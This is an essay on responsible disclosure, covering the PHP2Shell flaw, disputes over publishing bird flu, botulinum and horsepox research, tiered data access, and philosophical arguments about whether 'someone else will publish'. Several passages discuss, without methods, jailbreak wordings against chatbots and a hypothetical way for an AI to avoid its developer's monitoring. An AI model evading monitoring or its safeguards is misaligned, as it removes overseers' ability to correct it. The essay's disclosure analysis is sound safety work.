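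Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked, since the largest hosting companies had their fixes ready and there was no wave of break-ins. He also thought luck had played a part because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of a disaster, which might be due to the secrecy, the patches, the websites that went offline or the difficulty of the attack. There is no way to test what would have happened in October without one of them.

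The case is better evidence about the two months before the leak. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI was promoting its own programme, but the earliest known attempt came 67 days after Calif's report. A secret attack on a few chosen targets could have escaped notice. Still, a flaw that Chainguard could find in one night apparently went unused for more than two months, even as nearly 100 companies were told about it. Probably few attackers had thought to ask a model about that part of PHP. If Calif had published in August because anyone with a good model could find the flaw, attackers would have had ten weeks to use it before any website could install a fix.

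Secrecy only postponed the danger for some servers, because PHP's developers patch only recent versions. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to get a patch. He also cites an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive one. In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of them because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

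Details of another PHP flaw became public two days after the PHP2Shell patches, but the fix was not due until 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. This lack of coordination left PHP's users exposed to a published flaw for almost four weeks.

### Deadlines when AI finds the flaws

AI has been a reason both to delay disclosure and to speed it up. In *Scaling security with responsible disclosure* (2025), OpenAI set no fixed deadline for disclosing the flaws that its systems find in other people's software, because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which makers would need longer to repair. The Linux developers' rule of May 2026 instead treats a bug found with AI as public from the start, out of concern that someone else will soon find the same one.

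PHP has both problems. Its security team published 15 flaws between July and mid-October 2026 and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Lorenc said Chainguard was handling hundreds of disclosures a day. Shortening the deadline does not add people to do the repairs. Even with the whole team working on the problem, a 45-day limit would have forced Calif to publish nearly four weeks before the patches were ready.

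Keeping a flaw secret for that long has also become harder. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the case with a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008. Many companies had to repair it together, and they designed the patch so that it would not point directly to the flaw. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and the details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out, until a security company published them by accident. With PHP2Shell, new attack code appeared within hours of the patches. Moussouris thinks that the research community is now too large for polite requests to work, and that a hint is enough for skilled people to work out the flaw.

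In July 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI, Project Zero began to announce which product was affected by a flaw, and when the deadline would expire, within a week of reporting it. It wanted companies that build on the product to pass the fix on to users sooner. It kept back all technical details and did not expect the announcement to help attackers find the flaw. That was reasonable in 2025, but Chainguard needed little more than the name of a product to find the flaw discussed above. One case can't show how often such a hint would be enough, and many flaws are harder to find. Before announcing anything, the finder could test this by giving a public model the same hint.

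### Why disclosure suits software

AI researchers often draw on computer security when they discuss whether to publish. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Critics of the release also made this comparison. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild the model, objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because software flaws are often disclosed after only about a month.

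Shevlane and Dafoe warn that these arguments may not apply to AI. They explain that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users with little effort. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, since software has a constant supply of flaws and each is easier to find than a scientific discovery. A month's delay is reasonable when a repair takes a month, but we can't infer from that how long to wait when a repair would take years or is impossible.

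The 2003 attack on master keys met none of the three conditions for a good repair. Giving up master keys meant losing a useful feature, and somebody had to visit every door to change the locks. Matt Blaze, who published the method, came from computer security, where publishing a weakness is normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze noted that some people who wrote to him thought thieves had found similar methods before. So the lock book's 1853 claim that thieves already know about such weaknesses was probably true of some thieves in this case. But the new readers included other potential thieves, and owners who learned of the danger could do little about it.

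Nuclear engineering is even less like software. In the 1960s, a published design for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build better shelters. Defenders needed to know how large the explosion would be and how far radioactive dust would travel, and they could learn both without knowing how to enrich uranium. Some information about viruses is similar when no vaccine is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention drones, which can reach an oil facility from too many directions for defenders to simply block their path.

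They suspect that misuse of AI often resembles these cases because it exploits the way people live. The criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. This habit is useful, almost everyone has it, and nobody can release a patch for it. Some researchers suggest warning the public that what they read or hear may be fake. But constant suspicion is tiring and can make people reject things that are true.

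Shevlane and Dafoe give two reasons to doubt that detection software could be the missing patch. First, people can train an AI to evade a detector. When the team behind the fake news generator Grover used its detector to remove the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. Second, even a detector that works can be impractical. To catch imitated voices, a telephone company might have to analyse everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people as fakes.

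They tentatively conclude that publishing a significant fraction of AI research does security more harm than good, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They base this on a comparison of the fields' features, not on measurements of harm, so it is a good reason to examine each idea but a weak basis for a general rule. Software flaws can also be hard to fix. PHP2Shell's developers took two years to agree on a fix, their first patch was incomplete, and many servers will never receive one. Some software flaws therefore resemble the master-key attack more than the comparison suggests.

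### Which AI ideas resemble software flaws

AI has also become more like ordinary software since 2020, because companies now sell AI agents and can update them centrally. The table applies the three tests to several kinds of idea.

| Idea | Who could fix it | Would the fix be complete? | How would it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to make shops' AI agents pay false refund claims | A few suppliers | Mostly | The suppliers update their agents |
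| A wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards | The developer | For that wording, but a variation may work | Immediately, on the developer's computers |
| The same trick against an open-weight model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | No | Users would have to replace their copies |
| A way for an AI to avoid its developer's monitoring | Each developer with a similar monitor | Sometimes | Inside each company |
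| A better way to imitate voices | Banks, employers and families | No | Everyone would have to change a habit |
| A much cheaper way to train models | Nobody, because nothing is broken | No | It could not |

The refund fraud method is the closest to a software flaw. The suppliers can make their agents check claims against the shop's records or send doubtful ones to a person. This fix would not be perfect. Shops accept some claims on trust because checking them all would cost too much, and dishonest customers also deceive human staff. But it would stop one person from cheating thousands of shops automatically, which is the new part of the method. The usual routine fits this case, so the researcher can report the method privately with a deadline, and shorten the deadline if fraudsters start to use the method.

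The comparison with software flaws works less well for a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. The developer can block one wording within hours, so a private report is useful. But if the trick reveals a general weakness in how developers train models, each repair may leave many variations open, and publishing the principle would help people find them. Someone who reports such a trick should ask the developer what it has fixed before considering the matter closed.

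If only a few companies use a monitor, a way for an AI to avoid it resembles a software flaw. The companies can test the repair themselves, and a private report also keeps the method out of public text that later models might read. If hundreds of companies run similar monitors, whoever finds the method has the same problem as the PHP Foundation, which had to tell nearly 100 companies and lost control of the secret in the last few days.

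Defenders against voice imitation need much less information than attackers do. A bank can ring a customer back on a known number before it moves money, even if it doesn't know how the imitation works. A researcher can therefore tell banks how convincing the voices have become and withhold the method. But software makers usually need the details of a flaw to repair it, so the claim that defenders need the full idea is much more convincing for software than for many kinds of AI misuse.

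A disclosure deadline serves no purpose for a cheaper way to train models, because companies would have nothing to repair before it expired. The researcher could still tell a government or a safety institute, which might use the time to prepare for more powerful systems. But that preparation would not end in a patch, and the researcher would have no figure like the 71 days that PHP needed to help decide how long to wait.

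## Disputes over publishing gain-of-function research

A vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch, so a 90-day deadline is little use when a paper might help someone start an epidemic. In several disputes in biology, scientists who wanted to publish said that the information was already available. Editors and officials had to decide how much that mattered, and many of their reasons are on record.

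The longest dispute concerned gain-of-function research on pathogens, which gives them new or stronger abilities. Health officials can learn from such work which natural changes in a virus to watch for, but it can also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

### The bird flu papers

By January 2012, H5N1 bird flu had caused 577 laboratory-confirmed human infections, 340 of them fatal (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012, *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*). It hardly ever spread between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so easily. In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how human flu spreads. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka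 of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recalls in *H5N1* that the government turned to the board after White House security staff saw the manuscripts and were worried. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority to stop the journals from publishing. In December 2011 the board recommended that both journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members agreed.

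The members explained their reasons in a statement in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, and governments could prepare better once they knew that it could. But the details might help a person, organisation or government make such a virus. Google later divided its work on quantum attacks in the same way, announcing the result but withholding the method.

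Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta that September, with journalists in the audience. An editorial in Science Chronicle (2016) said that the government was acting too late, because two magazines had since reported how the team made the virus. But Fouchier and his co-authors wrote that they had presented their data "not in complete detail", and the board wanted to withhold only details. It was happy for the journals to print the finding that the Malta audience had heard. The talk was therefore a good reason to publish the finding, but a much weaker reason to publish the rest.

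Editors had known for years that information may already have spread by the time a paper reaches a journal. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) accepted that an editor might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because of the harm it could do. It added that scientists also share results at seminars, at meetings and online.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and they later extended the pause. This made other leading laboratories less likely to produce similar results while the argument went on, although it did not bind anyone who had not signed.

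### Who would receive the details

The board's plan relied on somebody giving the full papers privately to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, accepted the cuts on condition that the government wrote a plan for sharing the full versions. He was surprised to learn that no such system existed, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*, a report from the news service of a University of Minnesota research centre.

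Fouchier and his co-authors asked who would choose the recipients, and how. They wanted to include the health services of 16 countries and territories where the virus had infected people or animals, including China, Egypt and Iran. They also listed reference laboratories, makers of vaccines, drugs and tests, and other flu laboratories, some of which might otherwise create a dangerous variant without realising it. So many recipients seem unlikely to keep a secret for long, given what happened with PHP2Shell.

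In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva to look for a practical solution. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Some said that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new. The group also saw no quick way to choose recipients in many countries, send them the details securely and keep those details confidential. It concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers because health officials needed the information urgently. It preferred full publication once the public had heard an explanation and experts had reviewed the safety of the work.

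Fouchier's team made a similar argument, saying that it had used only published information and methods, and that the logic was obvious enough for other virologists to do similar experiments without reading the paper. There was some evidence for this. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier said that his team and Kawaoka's had separately found some of the same mutations, which shocked them both.

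However, both teams were expert, and the same agency funded both to study the same question, so their overlap is weak evidence of how soon a hostile group would reach the same result. Even with the public methods, a group without the paper would have needed a secure laboratory, animals and a good deal of time, and might have failed. A reader of the full paper would already have the result. Health officials also wanted those details, because they hoped to look for the same mutations in wild viruses.

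American policy made a compromise harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could only leave basic research open or classify it. Classifying the bird flu work was impractical because the scientists had done it in the open.

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

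The majority's main reason was that the revised papers did not seem to let anyone do harm in the near future. In its reading, the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Alberts likewise said that no ferret that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died, and that it killed only animals given extremely high doses. The majority also thought the data could help health officials monitor wild viruses, partly because of new evidence that the board did not publish. Finally, the majority feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to withhold useful information from them.

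The board did not give the Malta talk as one of these reasons. It said that both teams had used well-known techniques, but treated this as a reason for more caution, because other laboratories would probably try similar experiments and the government needed guidelines on whether they should go ahead. The majority also said that the board would have to reconsider if someone added the information needed to make a virus both lethal and airborne.

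Ken Berns, a member of the board, explained the reversal more bluntly to Holtcamp. He said officials had found that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. If Berns was right, the papers came out in full partly for a practical reason that would apply equally to a completely new idea.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They understood the modified viruses to spread through the air and thought they seemed as harmful as the original strain, which often kills people. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with a milder virus. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important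 ones. The dissenters also thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* describes a leaked letter from one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, who heads the research centre behind CIDRAP. He wrote that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce the result it did. Flu researchers with an interest in the outcome had dominated it, he said, and nobody who did front-line monitoring was there to say whether the data would help. Officials had also effectively ruled out redaction beforehand, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. Osterholm thought this only postponed the problem, because he had heard that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same questions.

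The 12-to-6 vote is therefore poor evidence of how the board would have chosen between full publication and a workable system of restricted access. Even the majority, which expected more research of this kind, asked the government to build such a system quickly.

In April, Collins (2012) accepted the board's advice in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the board first called for cuts. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government, which had invoked export controls, allowed it. The delay helped defenders less than it might have, because nobody had set up a way to give them the missing details.

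Ehrlich later argued that the review came far too late and that officials should have considered the danger when the teams first proposed the experiments. The board's secrecy also caused trouble, because leaks and mistaken reports spread while members were sworn not to discuss what they knew.

### Botulinum toxin in milk

Seven years earlier, Alberts had defended another disputed paper by arguing that its information was easy to find. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had estimated that, in some scenarios, hundreds of thousands of people would fall ill if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply. They wanted the government and the dairy industry to improve security. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish the paper in May 2005 when the US health department objected. The Reporters Committee for Freedom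 of the Press quotes an official's letter that called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists".

Check (2005) reports in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal waited a month and then published the paper without substantive changes. Alberts was then president of the National Academy of Sciences, which owns the journal. In an editorial quoted by Fox News, he wrote that a terrorist would learn nothing useful about doses and that anything else important was "already immediately available" to anyone with web access.

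*Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, an opinion piece from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, argued that poisoning milk was hardly a new idea, since in 1920 the British government said it had captured an Irish Republican Army memo about infecting soldiers' milk with typhoid. The piece also argued that publication helps defenders. After an Australian team published a worrying result about a mouse virus in 2001, scientists elsewhere began working on the problem, and by late 2003 an American university had announced a defence against an even deadlier version.

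Alberts's evidence was that the separate facts were online, which doesn't show whether anyone had combined them into an estimate of the damage an attack could do. That estimate was the paper's main contribution, and a terrorist choosing between many possible targets could learn from it that one was unusually promising. The typhoid memo has the same weakness, because a plot from 1920 isn't evidence of what terrorists in 2005 had thought of.

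In a reply published in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association objected that people who say "there is nothing new here" think only of organised terrorists, when publicity could also inspire criminals or mentally ill people who would never have searched for the facts. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Detlefsen's evidence was thin. He cited copycat crimes such as carjacking, but according to the research he quoted, the link between news coverage and copycat crime was unknown, and coverage mostly affects how criminals act rather than whether they do. The dairy industry also had a commercial reason to avoid frightening its customers.

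Detlefsen was more persuasive about what defenders knew. Wein had said that neither the industry nor the government was visibly acting to protect food from deliberate attack. According to Detlefsen, the Food and Drug Administration had raised this scenario with the industry in 2002, and dairies had since quietly changed their security. If so, the main defenders learned little from the paper, and the "already known" argument applied to them at least as well as to terrorists. Wein could still answer that public pressure makes officials and companies act faster.

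Secrecy may also have made Wein's estimate too alarming. Detlefsen said that unpublished government research, some of it from the 1950s, had found that pasteurisation destroys nearly all of the toxin. Without that research, Wein had to rely on published studies of other foods, which suggested that the toxin was harder to destroy. Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar, also disputed Wein's assumption that terrorists could easily get the toxin. If Leitenberg was right, the paper was fairly safe to publish because an attack was difficult, whether or not the information was online.

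By the time the journal decided, Wein had also summarised the scenario in *The New York Times*, so withholding the paper could have hidden only its calculations. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers around the world that covered the story, which was news partly because the government had objected.

Alberts did not apply the same reasoning in 2012, when he was ready to cut the details from Fouchier's paper even though the methods were in print and the finding had been in the news for months. He may have thought a pandemic virus far more dangerous. The paper also reported new experimental results, which no one could have found by searching the web.

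### Horsepox

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had rebuilt the horsepox virus from manufactured pieces of DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep the virus. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

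CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* quotes Evans as saying that his team had not described anything "that isn't well-known in the field", and that many other scientists could have done the work. The journal's committee on dangerous research agreed, saying that the study used known methods that scientists had already applied to other viruses, such as polio and influenza, and offered nothing new that specifically enabled anyone to make smallpox. Scientists had rebuilt the polio virus in 2002.

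The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied in *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (Pandora Report, 2018) that the comparison with polio was misleading. The horsepox genome is about 28 times as long as polio's, and nobody had built a virus that large before. The horsepox paper explained how the team had overcome several obstacles that do not arise with smaller viruses. Koblentz also noted that Evans had told the WHO that the work was a "stark demonstration" that the same could be done with smallpox, which suggests that not everyone in the field had already been sure of it.

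In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) defended the horsepox paper by saying that the world is full of talented scientists who don't need a blueprint. But they also stressed that the work was still difficult and required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Both statements may be true, in which case the paper could help people who are less skilled than the best virologists but more skilled than the novices in the uplift trials. These include trained scientists who might have given up at one of the obstacles that the paper shows how to overcome.

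Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the horsepox paper had reduced uncertainty for anyone trying to make smallpox. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biology expert who advised the WHO on smallpox research, as saying that the paper contained things Endy wouldn't know how to do. Some virologists thought the paper was no great technical advance, but Inglesby answered that it was still unwise to put all the details in one place. His answer fits Lewis and colleagues' comparison with a puzzle.

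Inglesby also questioned the benefit. Evans's team hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared a natural sample of the virus. The team could also have tested the vaccine without publishing how it had built the virus. Koblentz added that the United States already had a safer vaccine. Those who use the "already known" defence can show at most that publishing did little harm, and even a small added risk may be too much when the benefits are this doubtful.

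Noyce and Evans had a better argument about the long run. The cost of making DNA had fallen about 250-fold in ten years, so the work was likely to get easier whatever they published. They wanted governments to control the viruses and the materials for making them instead of trying to hold back the technology. Such controls would be needed in any case, but they take time to build, and delaying publication could have provided some of that time.

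### No unpublished case to compare

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that scientists later built another relative of the smallpox virus. Evans's supporters could say this confirms how widely the skills had spread, while his critics could say the horsepox paper had shown others how to do it. Both explanations fit, and choosing between them would require knowing what would have happened if *PLOS ONE* had rejected the paper.

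*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the main controversies over publishing research on dangerous viruses, including the rebuilding of the 1918 flu virus and the work on H5N1 and horsepox. In each case, the editors and advisers eventually chose to publish. No journal has kept a similar paper secret for ten years, so nobody can check whether other scientists would have published the same result or whether health officials would have suffered without it.

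No one has publicly traced an attack to any of these papers. This is only weak evidence that they were harmless, because such attacks are very rare and even a large increase in a tiny risk could go unnoticed for decades. The benefits are just as hard to measure. Officials may have watched for the H5N1 mutations because of the two papers, but they might have learned about the mutations anyway through private channels or later research. The list also leaves out any paper that a scientist or an editor quietly dropped.

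### Tiered access

In 2025 *Science* published a paper while keeping its most sensitive data behind a permanent system of restricted access, which nobody had managed to arrange in 2012. The paper is about the software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer has ordered part of something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

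A White House biosecurity official who read an early version advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025). Before publishing, the team privately alerted the makers of the screening software and helped them improve it, much as a security researcher would with a software flaw. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this work, which involved several organisations and industries. The improved software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work, so there was still a reason to withhold the data, which is seldom true of an ordinary software flaw after it has been patched.

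The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the data and code and sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts at IBBIS decides whether the request is legitimate. Approved researchers sign an agreement that limits how they may use the material and forbids them to share it. IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft, which employs several of the paper's authors, gave money to keep the system running.

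This system solves the problems that stopped redaction in 2012. Fouchier asked who would decide which people needed to know, and a named committee now makes that decision. Berns said no agency would take on the job, but an organisation outside government agreed to do it. The system was also ready when the paper came out, so the journal did not have to choose between printing everything and nothing.

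The problem was easier in some ways, however, because relatively few companies and specialists write or run screening software, whereas the bird flu data might have been useful to health services and laboratories in at least 16 countries. An approved reader can still leak the data. A skilled person might also recreate some of it, because the paper explains the general weakness and other people have similar AI tools. Tiered access makes sense only if recreating the data would take a misuser substantial work. It also gives a private committee power over who can do research, and applicants from countries with few well-known institutions may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

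Other organisations have applied the same idea to AI tools. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic give only trusted users access to certain AI systems for biology, and that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is developing a similar programme. Vetting the users of a tool has an advantage over vetting the readers of a data set, because the provider can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous, while a reader keeps what they have already learned.

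Government policy has concentrated on which experiments to allow. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also required agencies to suspend such research elsewhere until there was a new policy, and gave officials 120 days to replace the previous administration's 2024 oversight rules. Stopping an experiment avoids the question of whether to publish its results, as Ehrlich and Inglesby had wanted, but it does nothing about existing or unexpected results.

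*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal from August 2026, recommends that institutions and journals review risky papers before scientists submit them, and that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on when to cut or delay details. It also recommends secure platforms that give genuine researchers tiered access to dangerous data and record who has seen what. The NSABB had asked for much the same in 2012.

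An AI researcher who finds a way for models to avoid monitoring could use a similar arrangement. In the public paper, the researcher would state that the weakness exists and how serious it is, and developers who need to repair a monitor could apply for the details. Before the paper was ready to publish, someone would have to agree to hold the details and judge the requests.

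## If I do not publish, someone else will

A committee that guards the details of one paper cannot stop another team from publishing the same result in full. Researchers who expect this often conclude that holding back would lose them the credit and protect nobody. They rely on premise 4, that what matters is the difference this one decision makes. That premise is a claim about how to decide, so better data on misusers and defenders would not settle whether it is true. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, often using the example of a scientist who works on weapons.

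### The chemist, the bandits and the miners

The philosopher Bernard Williams described one such scientist in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The colleague isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the work faster.

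Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to accept the job, since his family would gain and the weapons research would go a little more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He argued that a theory undermines George's integrity if it requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient.

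This is a good defence of George's right to refuse, but it is less help to a researcher who cares mainly about other people's safety. Keeping quiet spares the researcher's conscience but does little to protect anyone else if the same idea comes out a week later.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover looked for an answer that does depend on consequences. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch. At first, each bandit steals one lunch. Later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's solution was to count a bean as a hundredth of a lunch instead of as nothing.

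The example is a reply to researchers who say their article adds only a little to what is already in print, but not to George's colleague, because George's refusal would not reduce the weapons research even by a hundredth.

Derek Parfit dealt with this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done any harm, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming uninvolved people, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

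Parfit did think we should consider what other people will do. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. If a fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform, "someone else will do it" is an excellent reason to let them, and you should go and save the ten.

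The examples are compatible because the replaced rescuer does something useful instead, while the second gunman gains nothing that could excuse the shot. The near-certainty that someone else will publish therefore gives a researcher some reason to publish if the article would also do real good, for instance by reaching defenders whom a private warning would miss, but very little if only credit is at stake.

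### Ten laboratories with the same idea

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore whether someone else would publish the same work and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. For a similar reason, they advise against judging a paper in isolation. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that nobody could control its text well enough to produce propaganda, but other researchers soon began to remove that limitation.

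An example with invented numbers shows why the prediction that someone else will publish can't always be trusted. Ten laboratories have the same hazardous idea. The first publication will do 100 units of harm, and later ones will add nothing. Each laboratory thinks its own article would do 5 units of good. A laboratory that considers only the difference it makes will publish if it is more than 95 percent sure that another one will. It will be that sure if it thinks each of the other nine has more than about a 28 percent chance of publishing.

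If all ten laboratories believe this, all ten publish, and each turns out to be right about the others. Together they do at most 50 units of good and 100 of harm. If each laboratory had instead thought that each of the others had a 1 percent chance of publishing, it would have expected its own article to do about 91 units of harm. All ten would then have kept quiet, and each would again have been right about the others. The idea is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the laboratories' expectations differ. They could change those expectations by talking to each other.

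This is the best argument for excluding counterfactual publication. It fails when one of the laboratories would publish regardless of what the others did. The delay model can show how much this matters. Suppose the researcher works at one of the ten laboratories and warns defenders privately, and that a defence takes a year. Each of the other nine would publish at a rate of once a year if left to itself.

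| What the researcher assumes about the other nine | Rate λ | Share of harm averted by silence |
|---|---|---|
| All will publish in their own time | 9 | 11% |
| Eight will keep quiet for the same reasons, and one will publish regardless | 1 | 63% |
| None of them counts | 0 | 100% |

Ignoring everyone else who might publish gives the bottom row, which is too optimistic if the ninth laboratory exists. A better rule is to leave out only people whose choice depends on the same reasoning or norm as the researcher's. Everyone else counts, including people who have never heard of the danger, companies with a strong commercial reason to publish, and governments and criminals who might spread the idea. The Linux developers' policy of treating bugs found with AI as public makes sense under this rule, because attackers, who follow no norm, may find the same bugs.

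The eight like-minded laboratories still pose a puzzle if the researcher can't contact them. Judged by ordinary counterfactual impact, the researcher's decision does not affect theirs. But if they are working through the same problem with the same information, the researcher's conclusion is at least evidence of what they will conclude. Supporters of functional decision theory go further and think you should choose as if you were settling what everyone who reasons the same way will do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. In practice, the researcher can often avoid the question by contacting the others, because an agreement gives each of them actual influence over the rest.

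Judging publications one at a time can mislead even someone who influences nobody else. Kosoy (2020), in *Needed*, asked AI safety researchers to agree on how to handle results that might also speed up dangerous AI. One reader suggested publishing a result if it does more for safety, relative to its effect on capabilities, than the world's other research does. The reply was that this rule goes wrong for people whose results usually have a much better ratio than that.

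Suppose that each year everyone else's research adds 5 units of progress in safety and 10 in capabilities, while yours adds 5 in safety and 1 in capabilities. You then get an unusual result that would add 0.6 in safety and 1 in capabilities. Its ratio of safety to capabilities is better than that of other people's research, so under the rule you should publish it. But at a combined rate of 11 units of capabilities a year, the extra unit brings dangerous systems about a month closer. In that month, you and everyone else would have added about 0.9 units of safety, which is more than the 0.6 gained by publishing.

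### The most optimistic person decides

Even if ten laboratories follow the same sensible rule, one may publish a dangerous idea by mistake because they may judge the danger differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the idea is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With 20 laboratories, the chance is about 88 percent. AI may therefore make the curse worse by helping more people reach the same idea.

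The calculation assumes that the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same reassuring article, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of publication would be closer to 10 percent.

The best remedy is to decide together. If the ten voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 1 in 7,000. When people can't consult each other, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest taking into account that your decision matters only if nobody else has published. That means asking whether you would still think the idea safe after learning that the other nine had all decided against publishing it.

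Researchers often consult only colleagues in their own organisation. A commenter on Kosoy's post pointed out that asking senior colleagues first stops the person with the laxest standards from deciding for everyone, but leaves the decision to the organisation with the laxest standards. With PHP2Shell, for example, one company out of nearly a hundred ended the secrecy early.

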